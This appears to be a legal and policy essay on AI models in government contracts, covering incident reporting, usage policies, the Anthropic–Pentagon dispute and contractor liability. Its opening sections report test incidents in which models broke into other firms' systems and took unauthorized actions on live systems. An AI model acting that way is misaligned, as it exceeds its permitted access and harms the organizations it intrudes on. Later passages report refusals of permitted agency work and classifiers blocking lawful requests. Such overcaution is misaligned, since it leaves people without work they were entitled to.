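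In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Either a correct network setting or a more cautious model could have prevented the break-ins. The partner resembled an integrator because it built the environment in which another firm's model acted. If each firm had investigated only its own part, the partner would have found a bad setting, Anthropic would have found a reckless model, and each could have blamed the other.

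Correcting the network setting would not have prevented every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate one, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. The institute's testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions on live systems. The models in both sets of tests were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often released products would do the same.

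Two of the three organizations in the July disclosure had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them on July 27, according to Forkast. Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that the same partner had built the test environments where all four occurred. If Anthropic had found the January incident promptly, it might have corrected the setting before the others happened.

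A 72-hour deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened those seven months. The cyber clause also would not have obliged Anthropic to tell the Pentagon about an intrusion into another firm's computers. If one of the victims had been a defense contractor with controlled information on the affected system, that victim would have had to report the intrusion, but it could have done so only after learning of it.

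A model can also do harm without breaking into anything. Suppose that during an internal test, a developer's model submits a false tip about a crime through a police department's public website. The police would probably have no way to tell that a model wrote it. The developer's records could identify the source, but the developer would first have to look for them. Because the model used the web form as any visitor could, there would be no breach for a security team to find. A model that filed false orders through an authorized supply account would be just as hard to catch with intrusion-detection tools.

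### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers firms that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so an integrator that rents a model has no duty under it.

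A loss of control over a model, or tampering with or theft of its weights, is a critical safety incident if it kills or injures someone. So is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The wrong supply orders clearly fit none of these categories. Anthropic's test incidents probably did not qualify either, since they caused no known injuries and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. On that reading, California law did not require the company to disclose them.

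The office must also give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. An integrator's engineer could use it, although few engineers outside the developer would have the evidence to show that an incident met the definition. Starting in 2027, the office will publish anonymized yearly summaries of the reports it receives. Buyers will not be able to learn from these summaries which product to stop using, as they could from a GIDEP report.

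New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law more closely, but kept a shorter deadline. A large developer will have 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred to report it to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A developer that is still deciding whether one has occurred may therefore have longer than 72 hours in practice. The safety clause in defense contracts is stricter on this point, because credible information is enough to trigger its deadline.

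The European Union's AI Act has separate reporting duties for models and for finished systems. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay." The article has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. That category could plausibly include break-ins like those in Anthropic's tests, though SB 53 probably does not cover them.

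Under Article 73, the provider of a finished high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days, or sooner for a death or a major disruption. The Act also addresses cases where one organization detects an incident and another must report it more directly than the US laws do. An organization using a high-risk system must tell the provider immediately if it identifies a serious incident, and the 15 days can start when the user, rather than the provider, becomes aware of it. But EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main high-risk rules until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so Article 73 will have little practical effect before those dates.

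All of these laws deal mainly with severe harm, which keeps the number of reports manageable. The defense clauses show that regulators can handle more. The Pentagon estimated in a Federal Register notice that 1,971 firms make about 16,200 filings a year under its cyber reporting rules, each taking an average of 25 minutes. The total includes several kinds of filing, so it overstates the number of incidents.

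### The wrong orders, day by day

Suppose the developer installs its update on day 0. On day 4, after complaints from several other customers, it recognizes that the new model misreads some kinds of instructions. On day 10, the wrong parts arrive, the agency complains, and the integrator traces the problem to the update. The table shows whether each rule would require a report and, if not, what change in the facts might trigger one. The final column gives the latest day for the first report under the changed facts.

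| Rule | Report required for the wrong orders? | What might trigger it | Who reports | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber clause, 252.204-7012 | Probably not | An intruder altered the assistant's instructions on a system holding controlled information | Integrator | 13 |
| Safety clause, 252.246-7003 | No | The wrong parts could cause a fatal brake failure | Integrator | 13, with written details by about day 17 |
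| GIDEP clause, 52.246-26 | No | The contract was not commercial, and the wrong items were defective or counterfeit | Integrator | 70 |
| California's SB 53 | No | The developer lost control of the model and someone was injured | Developer | 19, or 24 hours after discovery if lives are in danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Much the same as in California | Developer | 7 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Probably not | The model caused serious harm to property in the EU | Developer | 19 under the code of practice |
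| EU AI Act, Article 73, once the high-risk rules apply | No | A civilian buyer in the EU used the system for a high-risk purpose and suffered serious harm | Provider of the finished system | 25 |

If the agency bought the assistant through GSA under a contract containing GSA's clause for language models, the integrator would have until day 17 to give notice of the harmful change. If the integrator had also materially violated the clause, it would owe a separate notice within 72 hours. Neither duty would require the developer to warn the agency directly.

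The developer's silence between day 4 and day 10 may have added to the agency's $3 million loss. If the loss built up evenly over the ten days, it grew by $300,000 a day. A warning on day 4 would have let the agency stop the assistant and avoid $1.8 million of the loss. If the developer had taken a full 72 hours to send the warning, the agency would still have avoided $900,000.

An agency can write a better reporting duty into its contract with the integrator by borrowing from the existing clauses. The contract could require the integrator to report a rise in the assistant's error rate or an unauthorized action, even if there was no breach. As in the safety clause, the deadline could run from when the integrator receives credible information about the incident, with a short notice due first and a written account several days later. The integrator could also promise to keep the relevant prompts,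 responses and model version numbers for 90 days.

If the integrator had to report any month with 15 or more wrong orders, it would send about one false alarm a year at the error rate assumed above. Raising the threshold to 20 would reduce false alarms to about one every 24 years, but if the average really rose to 15 wrong orders a month, the integrator would report only about one month in eight. It could report smaller changes only to the developer, which could compare them with other customers' figures before anyone alerted the agency.

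The integrator would still need the developer to agree to pass warnings back. A developer might fear that a warning would invite lawsuits, reveal a weakness to attackers or cause customers to switch off a model that was mostly working. The defense rules partly address these worries. Notice under the safety clause is not an admission of responsibility, and a report under the cyber clause is not by itself evidence of poor security. GIDEP reports leave out trade secrets, and a firm that reports counterfeit electronic parts in a defense contract is protected from civil liability for the report if it made a reasonable effort to get the facts right.

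An integrator could offer the developer similar terms, including a promise to keep the details confidential and not to treat the warning as proof of a breach. It could not promise that the agency or other customers would do the same. If the developer refused, the integrator could ask other firms using the same model to exchange error reports. A group of 100 would be large enough to detect the rise from ten to 15 wrong orders, although its members might be competitors and would have to agree on what counts as an error.

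## Limits on use that the developer sets and the buyer rejects

In the supply-order example, the model failed at a task that all three parties wanted done. A developer can also forbid a task that the agency wants, commonly through a usage policy, which sets rules on what customers may do with a model. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided to stop accepting such rules where they were stricter than the law.

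### How a usage policy reaches the agency

The integrator agrees to the developer's use policy when it buys access to the model. The agency has no contract with the developer, so the policy binds the agency only if the integrator writes the same limits into the prime contract. An integrator that wants the sale may be tempted to leave them out.

Suppose the developer's policy forbids using the model to monitor individuals, but the integrator promises the agency any lawful use of the assistant. The agency later has the assistant search named employees' ordering records for signs of theft. If the search is legal, the agency has kept to its contract, but the integrator has broken its agreement with the developer. The developer may then cut off the integrator's access, which would also stop ordinary supply orders. The integrator would still owe the agency a working assistant. GSA's March draft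 would have put many integrators in a similar position by banning refusals based on company policy.

The integrator could attach the developer's policy to its offer to the agency, or get the developer's written consent to wider use before signing the contract. If the agency rejects the policy and the developer refuses consent, the integrator needs another model.

A contract term does not itself block a forbidden use of a model. The developer has to find out about the use, and can then suspend access or sue. A host can block requests as they arrive. The developer can also train the model to refuse, which works even on a network the developer cannot see, but a model has little means of checking who is asking or why. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic then worked with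 its partners and the government to enable the agency's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic offers national security customers a separate version of Claude called Claude Gov. The court found that the usage policy for Pentagon work was a "purely contractual limit." Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the tool could not block anything. So Anthropic would have had to learn of a breach from its partners, from officials or from the press.

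### Claude at the Pentagon

The Pentagon got access to Claude both through other firms' platforms and under Anthropic's own $200 million agreement of July 2025. The best-known platform is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gathers military data for commanders and runs on classified networks. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets inside Maven in the 2026 campaign against Iran.

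Anthropic's platform partners had accepted a policy that allowed much military work, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Using a model to propose targets does not necessarily violate the ban on autonomous warfare if a person decides whether to strike. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that the military said people made the final decisions.

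On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. It also directed them to use models free of policy constraints that might limit lawful military work. Tillipman reads the second instruction as covering technical safeguards and refusals as well as contract terms.

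The memo applies equally to integrators' and developers' contracts, but it cannot make a developer that sells only to the integrator change its policy. The integrator has to get the wider permission from that developer or find a supplier that will grant it.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were already negotiating over offering Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a term allowing it, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude for all lawful purposes. That term would have removed the mismatch between the two layers of contract by giving an integrator working for the Pentagon the same freedom as the Pentagon itself. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing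 law was not written to address.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal supply-chain risk designation on March 3.

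Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. One was an exchange between an Anthropic executive and a firm that supplied the Pentagon with software. Michael complained that Anthropic had questioned a use of its technology that was "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service" in its contract with the prime contractor. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news account of the later appeal, identifies the episode from press reports in the court record. According to those reports, Anthropic had expressed concern to Palantir about Claude's role in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on January 3. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

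The episode shows that a developer can alarm a customer two contracts away with a single remark. The Pentagon was not a party to the terms in question, and its evidence was that remark, made to its contractor. The California court found nothing in the record showing that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, or whether the executive's concern was ethical, legal or technical.

### Two designations, two courts

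Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Section 3252 of title 10, from the 2011 defense authorization act, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines that risk more broadly, referring to "any person" and including manipulation of a product to deny its function.

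On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on the 2011 law. She held that Congress had aimed the law at covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair process. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

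The Pentagon argued that its ordinary purchasing powers could not deal with the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin answered that this concern never appeared in Michael's memorandum and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with firms the government has barred. Her answer is somewhat persuasive, but barring a firm is a slow procedure meant for misconduct. An agency that only wants to keep a particular model out of a prime contractor's product would do better to say so in the prime contract.

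On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law does not require a bad motive, and that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude in the statutory sense when it trains the model to behave in certain ways, even if its reasons are good.

The judges also disagreed about the motive for the designation. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces an extract in which Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for two years while the company campaigned for AI safety, and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion, because Anthropic's two restrictions had also been in place for two years and the Pentagon first mentioned a supply-chain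 risk only after the dispute became public.

Much of the technical evidence favored Anthropic. Lin found it undisputed that a deployed Claude model does not change on its own and that Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The law firm Jones Walker noted that the D.C. Circuit had asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The majority reasoned that Anthropic would keep shaping the military's Claude through later versions, because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Anthropic does shape those versions, but the Pentagon tests each one and decides when to install it. Those tests should reveal a frequent refusal, though they could miss one that appears only in rare circumstances.

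### What the rulings mean for contractors

The D.C. Circuit treated Claude as a risk whether the Pentagon or a contractor built it into military systems. Anthropic had argued for less drastic measures, but the majority replied that Hegseth could make a clean break rather than conduct a "granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each prime contractor. An integrator therefore cannot keep Claude in a military supply assistant by showing that ordering brake pads is unrelated to surveillance or weapons.

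It is less clear whether the integrator's programmers may use Claude to write the assistant's software. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026) reports that the Justice Department told the California court in March that the designation applied only if Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on the particular project. The department said a contractor could use Claude for other customers, and could even write code with it for a national security system under a general license. So it matters more whether a subscription counts as a subcontract. But the department was describing the designation that Lin later struck down. The surviving one rests on the 2018 law, and the appeals court's concern with Claude's "integration" into Pentagon systems only suggests a similar distinction.

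In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome recommend that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. For a firm with mostly civilian customers, stopping could mean giving up a useful model to avoid a restriction that may not apply to it.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage," and she read "manipulate" as also requiring intentional subversion and deceit. She thought Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product. She also warned that the firm replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Her warning applies to integrators too, because if the Pentagon can exclude a model over its developer's terms, an integrator has to judge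 how each developer will behave in future negotiations that the integrator will not attend.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicts that the full court will agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for such a forecast. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal in the California case.

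### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later conceded that the company had rushed it. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use", and on sensitive subjects the contract refers to existing law and Pentagon policy, including the rules on autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing. Tillipman points out that outsiders cannot judge how this works without the full text.

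After a public backlash, Altman announced amendments on March 2. One bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable law. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. Tillipman worries that the word "intentionally" allows the system to turn up information about Americans during other tasks. If an analyst asks about a foreign company and the model returns a profile of its American accountant, the parties could disagree about whether anyone broke the term.

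In Tillipman's analysis, the two companies' terms differ mainly in who interprets them. Anthropic wanted express prohibitions that it could enforce. Under OpenAI's terms, the Pentagon decides what the law allows, and OpenAI can dispute the decision only afterwards.

OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had, because it hosts the model and says it can run its own classifiers. If a classifier blocked a lawful request, the safeguard would conflict with the "any lawful use" term, and Tillipman considers it unresolved which would prevail. Altman has said the safeguards may annoy the government, and has told employees that they do not get to make operational decisions.

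Even if the agency and the developer have both agreed to any lawful use, a classifier on a model hosted this way could still block one supply order in a thousand because the order mentions explosives. The contract between the agency and the integrator that builds on the model may not mention this problem. The integrator would need to know how to report a mistaken block and how quickly the developer would respond.

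### Who should answer for use

Supporters of the Pentagon's position argue that a supplier should not direct military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over them. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical vendor reserves control over lawful uses. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making an operation fail. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that officials call the company in real time to request exceptions, an arrangement no commander could sensibly depend on.

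Anthropic answered that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that the company was only declining to supply its model for two uses. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. A truck maker that declines to sell vehicles for use as gun platforms is not directing a war, and a buyer who knows of the limit can shop elsewhere. The case against supplier control is much stronger when a supplier wants to approve individual operations than when it sets a limit the buyer can read before signing.

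The two sides may have disagreed less about the uses themselves than their statements suggested. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But the limits of both terms are unclear, and someone has to decide whether a new use falls within them.

If the Pentagon rejects a developer's limits on use, the developer can reasonably argue that it should not answer for the result. Morgan Lewis's proposed test, which assigns liability to whoever controlled the conduct that caused a loss, would support that argument. Suppose the agency uses the supply assistant to decide which units receive scarce ammunition, a use the developer's standard policy would have forbidden, and sends the ammunition to the wrong place. If the developer gave up that policy at the agency's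 insistence, it can argue that the agency made the decision and should bear the loss. The integrator can argue the same if it did not advertise the assistant as suitable for rationing ammunition.

That argument weakens as the developer keeps more control. OpenAI's classifiers and monitoring give it information about use that Anthropic lacked, and an agency could ask why the company had not stopped a use it could see. A developer might then prefer to monitor less, but a contract could reduce that incentive by stating that monitoring does not make the developer responsible for the agency's choices, while still requiring the developer to report what it finds.

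A developer that gives up control over how its model is used is not excused for defects in the model. Permission for "any lawful use" does not guarantee that the model will perform every lawful task well, nor does it release the developer from the promises it has made. If an update makes the model misread part numbers, the developer's obligations are the same whether its usage policy has two prohibitions or none.

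Failures that the developer warned about are the difficult ones. Amodei told the Pentagon in writing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A buyer that insists on the right to use a model despite such a warning can hardly call the failure a hidden defect if the model then fails in the way described. An integrator between the developer and the buyer needs to pass the warning on. Otherwise it may have promised the agency a system fit for a purpose that the developer had told it to avoid.

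A usage policy therefore contains two kinds of rules, which the parties could separate. Some express what the developer is unwilling to support, and others describe what the model cannot do reliably. An agency that rejects the first kind could still ask for the second as a list of known limitations, which the integrator could test against and include in its own documentation.

Tillipman's objection is broader, since she doubts that contracts should settle these questions at all. A contract binds only those who sign it, and the parties can rewrite it without public debate, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did within days. The remedies also come late, because under an ordinary FAR contract, a contractor that objects to a use must usually keep performing and seek money afterwards. Ending the contract does not undo a use that has already happened, and may not be possible. The Washington Post reported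 that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

She concludes that Congress and the courts should decide questions about surveillance and lethal force. Laws such as the Fourth Amendment already limit what the government may do, whatever a contract provides, but she argues that officials increasingly use private negotiations to settle how those laws apply to AI. Her argument is even stronger when an integrator stands between the developer and the government, because the commercial agreement that sets the limits may never become public. A developer might reply that Congress has been slow and that a contract term is better than nothing in the meantime. The events of 2026 only modestly support that reply, because the Pentagon removed the supplier that insisted on its terms.

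### Taking a model out of a finished system

On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by September 1. The order also covered defense suppliers' contracts, and officials were to add the restriction to both current and new ones. Vincent later reported that the Pentagon was set to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

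Other agencies moved faster. GSA immediately suspended every Anthropic model on its USAi platform. An internal State Department message told staff to "strip them out as a sub," meaning to remove Anthropic as a subcontractor. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models.

Integrators therefore had to find out where they were using Claude. Lin's order describes defense contractors reviewing their reliance on it and often looking for ways to end it. One Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model to serve the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that members had lost contracts and might have to re-engineer their government products. Some did not know what to do about products containing code or other work made with Claude's help. The order does not describe how Palantir replaced Claude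 in Maven, which would be the most useful example.

The instructions also changed within weeks. Lin blocked the directives on March 26, and GSA restored Anthropic's products on April 3. The administration took steps to let employees and contractors use Claude again, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But on April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, so contractors still could not use Claude on defense contracts, MeriTalk reported. An integrator that sold the same assistant to a civilian agency and a military one could have removed Claude from both in March and restored it only for the civilian agency in April.

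Changing the supply assistant's model means rewriting the instructions and repeating the error-rate tests. With 180 days' notice, the old model can keep filing orders during this work. After an immediate cut-off, the agency's staff would have to place orders by hand.

If this work costs $150,000, the integrator will want the agency to pay. Under the standard commercial clause, 52.212-4, the parties can change a contract's terms only by written agreement, so the integrator could ask for the money before accepting a ban on the model. The agency might answer that the integrator chose the supplier and took the risk of losing it, but that argument is less persuasive when the government itself excluded the supplier. The integrator may still owe the developer its fee, unless their agreement lets the integrator cancel when the government forbids the model.

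An integrator could prepare by keeping a second model tested and ready, which would mean paying for another subscription and testing both models after every change. It would have to read the second developer's usage policy as carefully as the first developer's, because a spare model with the same two prohibitions could be excluded for the same reason.

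## Who pays when an outsider is harmed

Suppose the supply assistant also orders medicine for a military hospital. After the developer's update, the model misreads a unit and orders a blood thinner at ten times the usual strength. A nurse gives it to a patient without checking the label, and the patient bleeds severely, with damages of $2 million. The patient has no contract with any of the firms, so the patient cannot enforce the integrator's warranty and is not bound by the developer's liability cap.

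The patient can sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Tort law is mostly state law and does not require privity. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue Buick over a defective wooden wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer and another firm had made the wheel. Buick could have found the defect by inspecting the wheel, and buying from a reputable supplier did not excuse its failure to do so. An integrator that never tests the model it rents is in a similar position.

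Tort law helps the agency much less. Most states bar negligence and product liability claims for purely financial losses, so the agency's claim for $3 million of wrong parts falls under contract law.

The patient may also have a claim against the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits over the negligence of federal employees, such as the nurse. The government remains immune from suits over policy choices, which might include the decision to let the assistant order medicine without a pharmacist's approval. Serving members of the military generally cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service. A soldier's spouse could therefore sue the government over the nurse's mistake, while a soldier could file only an administrative malpractice claim. Either could sue the integrator and the developer.

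### Following the government's design

A contractor can sometimes defeat such a suit by showing that the government chose the feature that caused the harm. This government contractor defense comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed into the sea during a training exercise in 1983, and its copilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward because water pressure can hold an outward-opening hatch shut. The government's contract required the hatch to open outward.

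The Court held, five to four, that federal law can block this kind of state-law claim. The government is immune from suit over its own choice of a helicopter design. If juries could penalize the manufacturer for the same choice, manufacturers would raise their prices or refuse the work. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that Congress had considered bills to protect contractors and had not passed them.

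The defense applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

A general-purpose model will usually not meet the condition about specifications. The developer designed it for thousands of customers, and the agency asked only for an assistant that orders the right supplies. The Court used the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. The manufacturer can provide that capacity and include a safety feature that state law requires, so the two duties do not conflict. An integrator can likewise deliver a supply assistant that also checks drug strengths.

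Naming the model in the contract would change little. The Court considered an official who orders stock helicopters by model number and happens to get hatches that open outward. The government has no particular interest in that feature, so a suit over it can go ahead. An integrator required to use "Model X" might therefore recover from the agency under *Spearin* for extra work the model caused, but still have no defense if the patient sues.

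The integrator has a stronger defense if the patient's complaint concerns something the agency decided. Suppose the integrator proposed that a pharmacist approve every drug order, and the agency reviewed the design and told the integrator to remove that step because it was too slow. The defense could defeat a claim that the assistant should have had the step, because that claim challenges the agency's decision. The patient could still pursue a claim in the same suit that the integrator wrote ambiguous instructions about units.

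Conformity is hard to show when a model changes. If the agency approved the March release after detailed review and the developer replaced it in May, the model that misread the unit was not the one the agency approved. Even with a fixed version, suppose the contract permits five wrong orders in a thousand. The integrator would struggle to argue that the dangerous order "conformed" because it was one of the five, since the agency only tolerated those errors and did not ask for them.

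The duty to warn covers what the supplier knows. If the developer has learned from other customers that the new version confuses milligrams and micrograms, a general notice that outputs may be wrong probably does not warn the government of that danger, and the developer would then lose the defense. An integrator that had never heard of the problem could still meet this condition, which seems to reward ignorance. But an integrator that failed to test the assistant would still have difficulty showing that the government had approved the feature at issue.

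### War zones and broken instructions

Until April 2026, some contractors had a broader defense for work in combat zones. Two federal appeals courts, the Fourth Circuit and the D.C. Circuit, had blocked suits arising from combat activities when a contractor worked under military command, even if it had disobeyed instructions. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule 6–3 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al* (2026).

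Fluor, a military contractor, worked at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, where the Army required contractors to hire Afghans as far as possible. One of Fluor's subcontractors hired Ahmad Nayeb, whom the military had approved even though it knew of his past involvement with the Taliban. In 2016 Nayeb built a bomb on the base, partly with tools he had checked out but did not need for his job. He walked around unescorted for nearly an hour before setting it off, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries.

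Army investigators found Fluor primarily responsible. Its contract required it to oversee its staff and subcontractors, and base policy required it to keep people like Nayeb in constant view outside their work sites. Hencely sued for negligent supervision under South Carolina law.

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do what the suit challenges. The Army had required Fluor to hire Afghans, but Hencely claimed that Fluor had left one unsupervised, against the Army's instructions. South Carolina's duty of care did not conflict with those instructions. The Court let the suit continue without deciding whether Fluor was negligent.

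To end the suit, an integrator whose assistant harms a patient in a field hospital would therefore have to show that the military ordered or authorized the conduct at issue, not just that the harm occurred during a war. The opinion also makes *Boyle* harder to extend in peacetime, because Thomas stressed that many suits over military equipment can proceed, including those over stock models or features that the government's specifications did not cover.

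A hosted assistant looks more like a service than equipment. *Boyle* concerned an equipment contract, and in 2008 the Pentagon told service contractors not to expect protection under that case. They can rely on *Yearsley* (1940), in which a contractor built dikes on the Missouri River under military orders and the work washed away part of a landowner's property. The contractor was not liable because it had done what the government validly authorized. Under either case, the integrator needs evidence of what the government told it to do.

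Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, argued that state juries should not pass judgment on security at a base in an active war zone. Fluor had said it would blame the military, so its lawyers might question commanders about why they gave a former Taliban member access. Thomas replied that Congress could protect contractors if it wished, as it had already done for some, including those that carry out atomic weapons tests. AI cases could raise the difficulty Alito described, because an integrator sued over an order would want the agency's prompts, settings and approvals, some of them classified, to show that the agency caused the harm.

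### Asking the government to pay

A contractor that cannot block a claim may try to pass the cost to the government. Makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide the military used in Vietnam, tried this in *Hercules, Inc. et al. v. United States* (1996), a U.S. Supreme Court case. Veterans had sued the manufacturers over illnesses attributed to the chemical, and the manufacturers settled in 1984 for $180 million. Hercules paid about $18.8 million of that and asked the government to reimburse it.

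The manufacturers' lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the government had compelled them to produce the herbicide, under threat of civil and criminal penalties, and had given them precise specifications. The manufacturers argued that the government had impliedly warranted those specifications, as in *Spearin*, and had impliedly promised to cover claims by outsiders.

The Court rejected both arguments. The *Spearin* warranty did not cover claims third parties brought long afterwards. The Court was also reluctant to infer a promise to indemnify, because an open-ended one would generally violate the Anti-Deficiency Act. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Hercules, Inc. v. United States*, the existence of separate laws allowing indemnity also counted against the manufacturers.

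By settling when it did, Hercules gave up a defense that might have saved it the money. In 1987 a federal appeals court relied on an early form of that defense to dismiss the claims of veterans who had stayed out of the settlement, and the Supreme Court adopted the defense in *Boyle* a year later. An integrator facing the patient's claim should likewise not assume it can settle first and recover from the agency later.

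Public Law 85-804, from 1958, is one of the laws that allow indemnity. It lets the government promise to cover losses from "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks," including deaths and injuries among outsiders. A senior official, usually the head of the department, must approve the promise, and the contract must define the risk. The government pays only for losses that insurance doesn't cover, and it can refuse to pay if the contractor's top managers acted with willful misconduct or in bad faith.

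With the contracting officer's written approval, the prime contractor can pass the same protection to its subcontractors. This could matter to a developer whose model helps control explosives or a reactor. Ordering drugs for a hospital can be dangerous, but an agency would have trouble calling it unusually hazardous, and commercial insurance is available for such risks.

The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets the Department of Homeland Security designate an antiterrorism technology, which may be software or a service, and set the amount of insurance its seller must carry. That amount limits the seller's liability for injuries from an act of terrorism. If the department also certifies the technology, courts presume that the seller has the government contractor defense. Only fraud or willful misconduct in the seller's application to the department can defeat the presumption.

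Under the department's rules, injured people can sue only the seller, not its suppliers or customers. If an integrator sold a designated system for spotting bombs in luggage, the developer of the model inside it would be protected without applying. The patient's case involves no terrorism, so the act would not affect it.

### When a model is a component

Even if no defense applies, the patient still has to show that each firm did something that makes it liable. The integrator is easier to hold liable because it assembled the product and put it into use. The developer can argue that it supplied only one part.

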